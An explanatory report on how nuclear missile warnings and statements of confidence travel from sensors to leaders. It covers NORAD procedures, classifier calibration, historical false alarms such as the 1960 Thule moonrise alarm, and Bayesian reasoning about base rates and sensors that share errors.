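# Communicating machine confidence and uncertainty to nuclear decision-makers

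## How a missile warning reaches a leader, and what "confidence" can mean

Nuclear early warning means detecting missiles soon after launch and telling national leaders whether an attack is under way. The US military uses the term "attack assessment" for the judgement of whether a detected event is an attack and, if so, what kind. Data from satellites and radars pass through computers and several layers of officers before a warning reaches a head of government. Along the way, both software and people attach statements of confidence. A leader may have only minutes to act on such a statement, and misreading it could mean retaliating against an attack that never happened or failing to respond to a real one. Researchers have run almost no public experiments on national leaders facing a nuclear warning, so most of the evidence on how to word these statements comes from intelligence analysis and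 from studies of people working with AI.

The American warning chain is the best documented, though much of the public detail dates from the 1980s.

### From launch to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), divides the system into sensors, the computers and links that process their data, and the command posts where officers judge what the data mean. Satellites detect a launch first, when their infrared sensors pick up the heat of a burning rocket motor. Computers compare that heat with the signatures of earlier launches. Ground radars pick up the missile itself some minutes later. *On the Precipice*, a study by Hays (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the satellite layer now relies heavily on the Space-Based Infrared System.

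The data all go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes how four NORAD centers helped assess the data. The Missile Warning Center called the sensor sites to check that they had really detected a launch. The Space Center compared the object with the roughly 4,000 known to be in orbit, the Solar Center reported any solar activity, and the Intelligence Center added any relevant intelligence. NORAD's commander then combined all this into a single assessment.

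A newer description comes from a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. The instruction may no longer be in force. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy obtained by the Nautilus Institute, the research group Hayes directs. The instruction describes three stages. The first is detection, which means picking an event out of noise such as aurora or solar glare. The second is discrimination, which separates events that threaten US interests from those that don't. The third is notification of the command centres. The drafters accepted that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero.

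While this goes on, officers at the command posts confer by secure link. In the procedure that Hart and Goldwater described, duty officers first held a missile display conference to look at the data. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined them in a threat assessment conference, and they began steps to protect US forces. The president then joined in a missile attack conference. The names have since changed somewhat (the 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences), but Hays describes the same kind of escalation in today's system.

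Few alarms go beyond the early stages of review. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. There were only two threat assessment conferences that year. Nobody had convened a missile attack conference by 1980, and Marsh reported that this was still true in 1985. So a president who joined one would probably hear a live statement of confidence for the first time.

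Marsh also assigned each step an illustrative, unofficial time in minutes. She assumed a flight time of 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and 12 minutes for a missile launched from a submarine roughly 1,000 miles offshore. The ranges below cover early to late radar detection.

| Step | Minutes left, intercontinental missile | Minutes left, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite report | 28 | 10 |
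| System labels the event a threat or no threat | 27.5 | 9.5 |
| Radar detects the missile | 24.5 to 20.5 | 6.5 to 2.5 |
| NORAD's commander states high or low confidence | 24 to 20 | 6 to 2 |
| Left for the president, if a launch order takes 3 minutes to carry out | 21 to 17 | 3 to 0 |
| Left for the president, if it takes 6 minutes | 18 to 14 | 0 |

Marsh thought six minutes was a more realistic allowance for a launch order, given the shock and confusion that a real one would cause. Her table leaves out time lost in the conferences, which would leave the president less time. Sensors and computers have changed a lot since 1985, and processing is presumably faster, but missile flight times limit how much time faster processing can add. Hays puts today's warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles.

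Waiting for a more confident assessment leaves the president less time to decide. Marsh estimated that if the commander of NORAD did not wait for a late radar detection of an intercontinental missile, the president would have about 20.5 minutes to decide on a response, but only a low-confidence assessment to base it on. She expected any president to be reluctant to retaliate on that basis. With a submarine-launched missile, waiting for the radar could use up all the available time.

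### Why two kinds of sensor should agree

Checking a satellite report against radar is called dual phenomenology because the two sensors rely on different physical phenomena. Reflected sunlight can look like a rocket motor in an infrared satellite's data. Radar doesn't respond to heat, but an old rocket body falling out of orbit can look like an incoming missile in radar data. Since the two sensors tend to go wrong for different reasons, they are unlikely to report the same false launch, and their agreement is much stronger evidence of a real one than agreement between sensors that share a weakness.

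*Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) described a rule that no significant action would follow a satellite report until another kind of source had verified it. The article mentioned an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence", which presumably means something like a mass launch.

In Marsh's account, this rule also determined the confidence level reported to the president. NORAD's commander reported high confidence if more than one type of sensor had confirmed the launch, and low confidence otherwise. Operators of the Pave Paws radars, which watch for submarine-launched missiles, informed the commander's judgement by passing on their own confidence in each report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. NORAD does not appear to have published a current definition of its grades, so Marsh's version is best read as an example of how such a scale can work.

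Two limits affect what a leader can infer from the cross-check. It guards against sensor errors, but the best-known false alarms of 1979 and 1980 arose later in the chain, in NORAD's computers and communications equipment. Officers could dismiss the 1980 alarms partly because the sensors showed nothing. The cross-check also can't show whether a real launch is an attack, however certain the detection is. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during troop training, and the projected impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, according to a declassified account at the National Security Archive, once officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

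Standards for warning also depend on the user. Hayes found that the 2011 instruction requires strategic warning, the kind that goes to the president, to be "unambiguous". Commanders in a regional theatre, whose forces may need to take cover at once, accept more false reports to get warnings faster. Hayes is sceptical of requiring unambiguous warning because real information is usually degraded, and he thinks a system designed around unambiguous data is likely to mislead. The requirement also seems awkward for anyone who needs to tell a president that the evidence is mixed.

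### Russia and other countries

Much less is public about other countries' procedures. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) recounts the best-known Soviet case. On 26 September 1983, a newly installed early-warning system wrongly signalled a small salvo of US missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later reported that he had defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. In effect, Petrov judged for himself how much confidence the alert deserved, and the leadership never received it as a warning. The case reveals little about how Russia grades or words its warnings today.

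Canada and Britain share parts of the American warning system. NORAD's commander warns both the Canadian and American governments, and in the 1980s the radar at Fylingdales in England sent its data to both NORAD and the Royal Air Force. Hayes published his analysis hoping that other nuclear-armed states would begin to reveal their own procedures, which suggests they have released little.

### Four things that go by the name of confidence

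Marsh's "high" and "low" confidence describe trust in a report from the sensors. People also use "confidence" for at least three other things, and the rest of the subject is hard to follow unless the reader distinguishes the meanings.

A *model score* is the number, usually between 0 and 1, that software assigns to its classification of an event. *System confidence* is the warning command's graded statement of how much it trusts that the warning system is reporting a real event. *Likelihood* is the probability that a stated event, such as an attack, is happening or will happen. *Analytic confidence* is how well the sources and reasoning behind a likelihood judgement support it.

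In an invented example, a satellite detects a single hot plume rising from the North Pacific one night, and software classifies it as a ballistic missile launch with a score of 0.97. A few minutes later, a radar in Alaska picks up an object on a matching path. Analysts can't yet rule out an impact in Alaska. They doubt that this is an attack, because there is no crisis, an attacker would be very unlikely to launch only one missile, and a foreign navy has tested missiles in those waters before. But their only evidence of a test tonight is a week-old report from one source, and nobody has reached that navy's government.

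| Kind of confidence | Question it answers | Who or what supplies it | Value in this alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model score | How strongly does the software favour "missile launch"? | Classification software | 0.97 |
| System confidence | Is the warning system reporting a real event? | NORAD's commander | High |
| Likelihood | Is the United States under attack? | Analysts and senior officers | About 5% |
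| Analytic confidence | How good is the basis for that 5%? | The same analysts and officers | Low |

These values don't contradict one another, and one can change while another stays the same. If the radar had detected nothing, system confidence would have dropped to low, but the score would still be 0.97 because the software computed it from the satellite data alone. If war had broken out the day before, the likelihood of an attack would be far higher, even with the same score and the same agreement between sensors. And if analysts obtained three more independent reports, some suggesting an attack and others not, they might keep their estimate at 5% but have more analytic confidence in it.

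Suppose the president, woken by the call, hears only that NORAD has "high confidence". Under Marsh's definition, this means that two kinds of sensor have confirmed a launch. The president could easily take it to mean that an attack is very probable, which in this case is far from true. Marsh noted that a mass launch strongly indicates a real attack, but that a single missile assessed with high confidence would leave the president with an extremely difficult decision. Passing on the 0.97 instead would probably make things worse, because it looks like the probability of an attack. It is at most the probability of a launch, and only if the software is well calibrated, so that about 97% of the events it scores at 0.97 turn out to be launches.

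### Where AI stands in late 2026

Computers have been part of the warning chain for decades. Existing early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (Agahi, 2026). Machine learning is starting to appear in peripheral roles. Agahi notes that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. It is not public whether NORAD's assessments now draw on this kind of output.

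The Pentagon seems to be pushing AI harder in other areas than in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), two analysts interviewed by the outlet War on the Rocks, think that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, with some progress on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Hays thinks that AI could eventually merge data from many sensors and, if designers get it right, reduce false alarms and give leaders more time to confer. But he also asks how the military should weigh lower-quality data from new satellites that lack the certification required of nuclear command systems. Merging also creates a problem for confidence statements, because if software combines satellite and radar data into one score, the people who receive it can't tell from the score whether the two sensors agreed.

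China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must maintain control of nuclear weapons. A policy statement in the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 says that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US Strategic Command, went further and promised that a human would be "in the loop" for actions critical to informing such decisions as well as executing them.

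A solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is the clearest recent sign of demand for machine confidence figures. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks companies for AI software that combines video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Responses are due on 24 September 2026. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and ideally within two. Its outputs must include "transparent reasoning, confidence scoring, and data provenance". DIU also wants "actionable, confidence-scored alerts" for workflows that include an analyst, workflows that a human supervises, and automated workflows.

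DIU is requesting prototypes, and nobody has fielded the system. Its project description doesn't mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), a Defense News report, presents the project as an aid to missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. But the project covers some of the same kinds of data as the nuclear warning chain, and DIU doesn't specify what a confidence score should measure. A vendor could apparently meet the requirement by supplying only a model's score.

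## Where a machine's confidence figure comes from and when it is accurate

Most classifiers compute a confidence score on the way to their answer, so a vendor can supply one with almost no extra effort. Finding out how often events with a given score turn out to be real is harder, and for nuclear warning some of that work may be impossible.

### From sensor data to a score

A classifier is a program that assigns an event to one of a fixed list of categories. Suppose an infrared satellite detects a hot spot, and the categories are missile launch, reflected sunlight and fire. The software turns the satellite's readings into numbers, such as how bright the spot is, how its brightness changes from second to second and how fast it moves. For each category, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw total. A neural network, the usual kind of classifier today, does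 many rounds of this and uses the results of each round as input to the next.

The weights come from training. Developers run the program on thousands of past events whose causes they know, and a training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the correct categories get higher scores.

Raw totals can be any size, so the software converts them into scores between 0 and 1. The standard formula, softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total and divides by the sum:

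$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw total for category $i$. If the totals are 4 for a launch, 1 for sunlight and 0 for fire, the launch gets a score of 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or about 0.94.

Softmax produces scores that add up to 1 whatever the totals are, so the fact that these three scores add up to 1 doesn't show that they are accurate probabilities. If all three totals doubled, the launch score would rise above 0.99, even though the satellite had detected nothing new and the ranking of the categories was the same. Training tends to enlarge the totals, because once a large network classifies nearly all its training events correctly, larger totals can still improve its results on those events. The scores then move closer to 0 and 1 than the network's accuracy on new events justifies.

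The formula also has no category for "something else". If the satellite detects a kind of object the developers did not anticipate, the software still divides a total of 1 among launch, sunlight and fire, and launch may get most of it. The scores also have a base-rate problem, because they depend on the mix of events in training. If half of the training events were launches, the software scores each hot spot as if half of all hot spots were launches.

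### Comparing scores with what happened

Calibration is how closely a model's scores match how often the events turn out to be real. Developers measure it by running the finished model on cases they held back from training, grouping the cases by score and counting how many in each group were real.

Suppose the software gave 1,000 alerts a score of 0.9, and 700 of them turned out to be real launches. About 900 would have been real if the score were well calibrated, so the software is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The simplest fix is to report 0.7 whenever the software computes 0.9.

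Real models produce a range of scores, and developers often fit one correction to all of them. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw total by the same number, the "temperature", which they choose so that the scores match the held-out outcomes as closely as possible. With two categories, a temperature of about 2.6 turns 0.9 into 0.7. It also turns 0.99 into about 0.85, and only more held-out cases can show whether 0.85 is right for those alerts. Temperature scaling never changes which category has the highest total, so it doesn't make the software any better at telling launches from sunlight. The software still produces the 300 false alerts, but gives them more accurate confidence scores.

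Two measures of accuracy are common. For expected calibration error (ECE), developers sort events into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of events that were real. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more events:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{share real}_b - \text{average score}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of events in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of events. For the 1,000 alerts alone, the ECE is 0.2. Suppose the same software also gave a score of 0.1 to 9,000 other events, of which 900 were real launches. That bin has no gap, so the ECE for all 10,000 events is only 0.02. A vendor could truthfully advertise a calibration error of 2% for software whose highest scores are off by 20 percentage points. A warning centre mostly acts on high scores, so it would do better to ask for the gap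 in the top bin.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a real event and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. For the 1,000 alerts it is:

$$\frac{700 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 300 \times (0 - 0.9)^2}{1000} = 0.25$$

Anyone who gave every alert a score of 0.5, without looking at the data, would also get a Brier score of 0.25. Correcting the software's scores to 0.7 lowers its Brier score to 0.21. The remaining 0.21 is due to the software's inability to tell the 700 real alerts from the 300 false ones. ECE doesn't measure this weakness. With every alert at 0.7, it falls to zero on these cases, even though the scores don't help pick out the real launches.

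The observed rate is also less reliable when it comes from fewer cases. With 1,000 alerts, chance could easily move the observed 70% by about 3 points in either direction. With only 10 alerts, 7 of them real, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### Noisy data and missing knowledge

Two hot spots can both get a score of 0.6 for different reasons. The first is a faint glow behind cloud, and 60% of the thousands of similar glows in the model's training data were launches. Statisticians call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise or chance in the data. More training wouldn't reduce it much, but a better view would. The second hot spot is bright and clear but comes from a new type of rocket that wasn't in the training data. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more examples of the new rocket would reduce it.

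In the first case, it probably makes sense for the officers on duty to wait for radar if time allows. In the second, they might call someone who knows about foreign rocket programmes. They cannot tell from the score alone which case they are in.

Developers can partly separate uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by gaps in the training data by training several versions of a model, each with different starting weights. If all the versions give the glow about 0.6, the uncertainty is probably noise. If half of them give the new rocket 0.95 and the other half 0.25, the average is again 0.6, but the disagreement suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data were sufficient, because versions trained on the same data share its gaps and can all be confidently wrong about the same object.

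Language models, which a system like the one DIU wants might use to read intelligence reports, have a similar problem. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), an Idaho National Laboratory conference paper on their use in civil nuclear power, presents ways to measure a model's uncertainty, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. The paper recommends using these measures to catch answers that are too uncertain, but cautions that a model "can be very certain of an inaccurate answer". Missile warning is very different from civil nuclear power, but the same caution probably applies. Low confidence is a useful reason to check an answer, or for the system to decline to give one, but high confidence doesn't remove the need to check.

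### When conditions change

Held-out cases usually come from the same sensors and period as the training data, so a correction based on them is reliable only while new events resemble the old ones. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on.

A corrected score that was right when the developers set it can become inaccurate as conditions change, and even less accurate than the original score. Suppose the developers have corrected the score for the 1,000 alerts to 0.7. A company then launches a fleet of reflective satellites, and the number of false alerts with this score doubles from 300 to 600. Now 700 of 1,300 alerts are real, or 54%, but the software still reports 0.7. If a sensor upgrade had instead cut the false alerts to 50, about 93% would be real, and the original 0.9 would have been more accurate than the corrected 0.7.

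Operators may not be able to tell from the scores alone that any of this has happened. They have to investigate the alerts, find out which were real and count again. Weather forecasters can do this every day because they soon learn whether it rained. A warning centre can do it for false alarms and test launches, but it has no attacks to count.

### Why nuclear warning is a hard case

No country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so developers can learn from real launches but not from real attacks. In 1966 and 1967, an American network that bounced radio signals off the upper atmosphere detected 198 of 210 Soviet test launches of intercontinental missiles, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon. That is 94%, and with 210 cases the true detection rate was probably between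 about 90% and 97%.

This is decent evidence about how often the network detected a test. But in an attack, many missiles might rise at once while the attacker tried to interfere with the receivers. Software trained on this record also can't learn to distinguish an attack from a test, because every example is a test.

Developers can use simulated attacks to supply the missing data, but someone has to decide how many missiles the enemy fires, from where, on which paths and with what decoys. If a model is perfectly calibrated on these data, its confidence figures match how often it is right in the simulation, but nobody can check in advance whether the simulation matches the enemy's plans.

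Simulations can also cause false alarms. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) recounts how, in November 1979, data from software that simulated a Soviet attack ended up on NORAD's live displays. A model trained on simulations would have protected poorly against this accident, because the simulated missiles would have looked just like its training examples and it would probably have given them very high scores.

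An enemy can also cause dataset shift on purpose, choosing changes that the system handles badly. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, was the main American system for detecting intercontinental missiles in the 1960s. Wainstein and colleagues noted that an enemy could deceive the radars or black them out, although commanders might take such interference as a sign of attack. After tests in the summer of 1961, the Air Force's Air Defense Command asked for ten countermeasures to jamming, at an estimated cost of over $40 million, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the command's official history. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union also began testing weapons that travelled part of the way in orbit and could avoid the radars' northern coverage.

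Even without an opponent, very low error rates take a lot of evidence to support. Suppose that a system makes errors at a true rate of $p$. The chance that it gets through $n$ independent cases without any error is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

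Under what statisticians call the rule of three, a system needs about 3,000 independent cases without an error to support an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If it makes one error, it needs about 4,700 cases. Even a perfect record over 210 test launches would have supported only a miss rate below about 1.4%.

Even a system that runs day and night would need 38 years to collect three thousand cases at the 1979 pace of 78 possibly threatening detections a year. The cases must also be independent. A thousand readings of one object, or a thousand alarms with the same cause, amount to something closer to one case. And they must be relevant to the error rate being estimated. A clean record of dismissing harmless objects supports a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how often the system would miss an attack.

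### The moonrise alarm of October 1960

The best-known example of a warning system detecting something its designers hadn't planned for comes from the BMEWS radar at Thule in Greenland. NORAD's history for early 1961 dates the site's initial operation to 30 September 1960. On 5 October, the moon rose in front of the radar, and the echoes set off an alarm at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado.

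Ray explains that the radar swept two flat beams, or "fans", across the sky, one above the other. An object crossed the lower fan and then, 20 minutes later, the upper one. That is very slow for a missile whose whole flight would last 33 to 46 minutes. The alarm went to level five, the highest at the time, but NORAD's staff treated it as false because the computers never predicted any impact points. Wainstein and colleagues give the same reason and add that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false.

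BMEWS failed in the same way as a modern classifier that has no category for "something else", although it didn't use machine learning. In its 1957 requirements, the Air Force had told the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it hadn't mentioned the moon. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, stresses that the problem came to light only once the system was in use. Thule was also incomplete, because builders had only started work that month on a planned tracking radar that would follow individual objects and help to reduce false alarms.

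McManus (1996), a former technician at the site, writes in the memoir *BMEWS* that the angles and speeds of the echoes didn't fit the system's model of a real threat, but that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computers. Engineers then built a device that changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. A moon echo takes over two seconds to come back, so the receiver had moved to another frequency by the time the echo arrived.

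Ray describes more surprises. Test equipment used in maintenance and vehicles driving near the antennas caused spurious reports, which were easier to dismiss because they appeared in only one fan. Then satellites and their fragments began to trigger both fans, at Thule and at the new site in Alaska, until engineers installed a fix in July 1961. Each fix dealt with a cause that had already produced false alarms and did not help engineers predict the next one.

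Accounts of the night itself differ widely:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
| *4-Minute Nightmare*, a press article from the early 1960s | A false signal of one missile |
| Time's *television actuals*, on a television re-creation | More than a hundred unknown objects |
| Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* | Nearly 1,000 missiles |
| McManus | Thousands of threat warnings |

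Accounts of the alarm differ in mood as much as in their numbers. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. McManus describes analysts shut inside Cheyenne Mountain for hours, but NORAD's operations centre was then in an ordinary building at Ent Air Force Base. In another version, from the newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), the Canadian officer in charge, Air Marshal Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, which made a Soviet attack very hard to believe. If the story is true, Slemon used evidence that no radar could have included in its score.

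The most famous detail is that the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. Wright gives this figure without naming a source. History News Network's *A History of Nuclear False Alarms* describes it as a "99.9 percent chance" that missiles were on their way, which changes the system's reported certainty into a probability of attack. The two official accounts, Ray's history and Wainstein and colleagues' description of the alarm, do not include the figure. It may well be older than Wright's post, but its origin is unclear.

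Ray records an alarm level. He also lists the main information on NORAD's displays, including launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact, a "threat summary index" and alarm level decisions. His list doesn't include a probability of attack. The most likely explanation is that someone later translated "level five, the highest" into a percentage, though no document proves it.

Even if a computer did produce the 99.9% figure, it can't have been a calibrated probability. Under the rule of three, supporting it would have taken about 3,000 independent alarms at that level, all of them real attacks. Thule had been operating for five days, and there had been no attacks. NORAD's staff reached the right answer by checking a separate output, the impact predictions, which was empty. They couldn't have made that check if they had received only a confidence figure.

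## From an alarm to the probability of an attack

A warning system that detects 95% of attacks can still produce alarms that are almost all false. The 95% is the probability of an alarm if there is an attack, but a leader needs to know the probability of an attack if there is an alarm. The probability of an attack also depends on how often the system raises false alarms and on how probable an attack was beforehand. A system that sounded its alarm constantly would detect every attack, but its alarms would not help a leader tell whether one was happening.

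### The same alarm in calm and in crisis

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an attack are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. With a vertical bar meaning "given", the rule is:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{no attack}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}$$

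The last fraction is the probability of an attack before taking the alarm into account (the base rate), written as odds. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the alarm is if there is an attack than if there is none.

As an illustration, a warning system might have a 0.95 probability of sounding an alarm in an hour when an attack takes place and a 1 in 10,000 probability in any other hour. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.0001 = 9,500. In a calm period, the base rate of an attack might be 1 in 10 million for that hour. The odds of an attack after the alarm are then 9,500 × 0.0000001 = 0.00095, a probability of about 0.1%. In a severe crisis with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds are about 9.5 and the probability is about 90%.

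The false-alarm rate in this example, about 0.9 a year, is fairly realistic. The model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses data showing that NORAD held six threat assessment conferences in the seven years from 1977 to 1983. The base rates are much more speculative. The calm rate amounts to about one attack every 1,100 years, and the crisis rate to a 27% chance of an attack over 13 days.

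The detection rate, which a vendor is most likely to advertise, hardly affects the result. Raising it from 95% to 100% would leave the probability of an attack after an alarm in a calm period at about 0.1%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise that probability to about 1%.

The details of an alarm also have likelihood ratios. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that Petrov, the Soviet officer who refused to pass on the 1983 alert, explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Suppose only one attack in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, but every false alarm would show that few. The likelihood ratio would fall from 9,500 to 9.5, and the probability of an attack would be only about 1%, even in the crisis.

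A model score needs a similar conversion before anyone can use it as evidence. If half of a classifier's training examples were launches and the classifier is well calibrated on that mix, a score of 0.97 means the odds of a launch are 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. The odds of a launch in the training data were 1, so the likelihood ratio is also about 32. If only one hot spot in 1,000 is a launch, a score of 0.97 corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

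### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates also sounds an alarm in the calm period. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the second alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by another 9,500, from 0.00095 to about 9. The probability of an attack is then about 90%.

But suppose that one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also strikes the second. Once the first has sounded, the second has a 0.95 chance of sounding if there is an attack and a 0.1 chance if there isn't. Its alarm multiplies the odds by only 9.5, and the probability of an attack is about 0.9%. Even a small overlap matters a great deal:

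| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that also strike the second | Probability of attack after both alarms, calm period |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| All of them | 0.1% |

Adding more sensors with the same weakness wouldn't solve the problem. If one in ten false alarms affects every sensor at once, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour that they will all sound without an attack. However many sensors there are, their agreement can't raise the probability of an attack in calm times above about 1%.

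Counting false alarms can't show that the overlap is small enough either. By the rule of three, supporting an overlap below 1 in 1,000 would require about 3,000 false alarms, and collecting them at this rate would take more than 3,000 years. Engineers instead have to study what the sensors share.

A 1987 analysis by Carter warns that a system with redundant sensors may defeat itself if the sensors share a failure mode (summarised in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2018). *An Example in Which System Integrity is Critical*, a chapter on the security of the missile launch process, notes that people generally assume that satellite and radar data are independent. It considers coordinated corruption of both unrealistic and sees the greater danger in the systems between the sensors and the decision, where an error could produce a false "recognition" of an attack.

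The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit that description. Forden writes that the simulated strike in 1979 appeared at NORAD, the Pentagon and the alternate command centre in Maryland. The three displays agreed because a single training tape had caused them all, and the raw sensor data showed no missiles. In 1980 a faulty chip made the displays jump from two missiles to none to 200, and the command posts' numbers didn't always match, which made the alarm less believable.

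The same reasoning applies to software that uses machine learning. Two models that analyze the same satellite image produce two interpretations of one observation. Models that use data from different sensors may still share training data, a map database or a supplier's faulty update. A display that reports agreement between two sources should therefore show where their data and software come from. Otherwise, the reader may multiply the odds by 9,500 when the correct factor is 9.5.

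Even perfect sensors will all detect a test missile or a research rocket, because it is a real launch. In January 1995, Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket resembled a US Trident missile, and President Yeltsin activated the device that linked him to his military advisers. Forden thinks the lack of any sign of launches from the American missile fields reassured the Russians.

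The absence of an expected signal is also evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, argue that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted at the time. In the crisis example, if the second sensor should have detected the missiles by now and hasn't, the probability of an attack falls from 90% to about a third.

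### Who supplies the base rate

Whoever chooses the base rate largely determines the answer, and the published figures that might serve as a starting point are far apart. Barrett and colleagues quote a rough estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman that US-Russian nuclear deterrence fails at a rate of about 1% a year from all causes. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, used records of wars between states since 1816 to estimate an 8.8% chance per year of an attack on a NATO country. Spreading these evenly over the hours of a year gives very different readings of the same alarm:

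| Base rate | Per hour | Probability of attack after one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative calm period | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Failure of deterrence, 1% a year | About 1 in 900,000 | 1% |
| Any attack on a NATO country, 8.8% a year | About 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Illustrative crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |

Neither published figure measures the probability of a deliberate nuclear attack. The 8.8% is based almost entirely on conventional wars, and the 1% includes wars that start by mistake. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman acknowledges significant challenges in applying risk methods from nuclear power and spaceflight to deterrence. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford research summary, treats these probabilities as degrees of belief and warns that the figures may be "fuzzy" because evidence is so scarce.

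Sensor operators and software developers seem the wrong people to choose the base rate, since they have no special knowledge of a foreign government's intentions. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an intelligence analyst first assigns probabilities to the adversary's intentions and capabilities, then updates the assessment of the crisis as each signal arrives. The analyst can write down the base rate before any alarm, so that a frightening display can't influence it.

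The model assumes that the analyst and the leader agree on how bad each outcome would be, and it doesn't reconcile the views of analysts who disagree. A leader might also know something that the analyst doesn't, such as what the other side's president said on the phone an hour ago. For these reasons, the leader probably needs to see the base rate, whoever sets it.

### Counting political tension twice

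Tension belongs in the calculation once, as part of the base rate. It can easily enter again through the warning command's statement of confidence.

The nuclear command analyst Bruce Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, described a Cold War procedure in which NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In Marsh's stricter account, high confidence required two kinds of sensor. Under Blair's version, intelligence about rising tensions and one faulty satellite report could produce the same "high confidence" as a satellite and a radar that agreed.

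Treating tension as equal to a sensor works only in an extreme crisis. In the worked example, moving from calm to crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10,000, slightly more than a second independent sensor would. If tension had raised the odds only a hundredfold, one alarm would imply a probability of attack of about 9%, and "high confidence" would be badly misleading.

A president who hears "high confidence" during a crisis may not know that the analysts' estimate already takes the crisis into account. Suppose the analysts put the probability of an attack at 90%, partly because tensions are high. The president, who has been reading alarming cables all week, then multiplies the odds by ten to allow for the same tensions. This raises the probability to about 99% without any new evidence.

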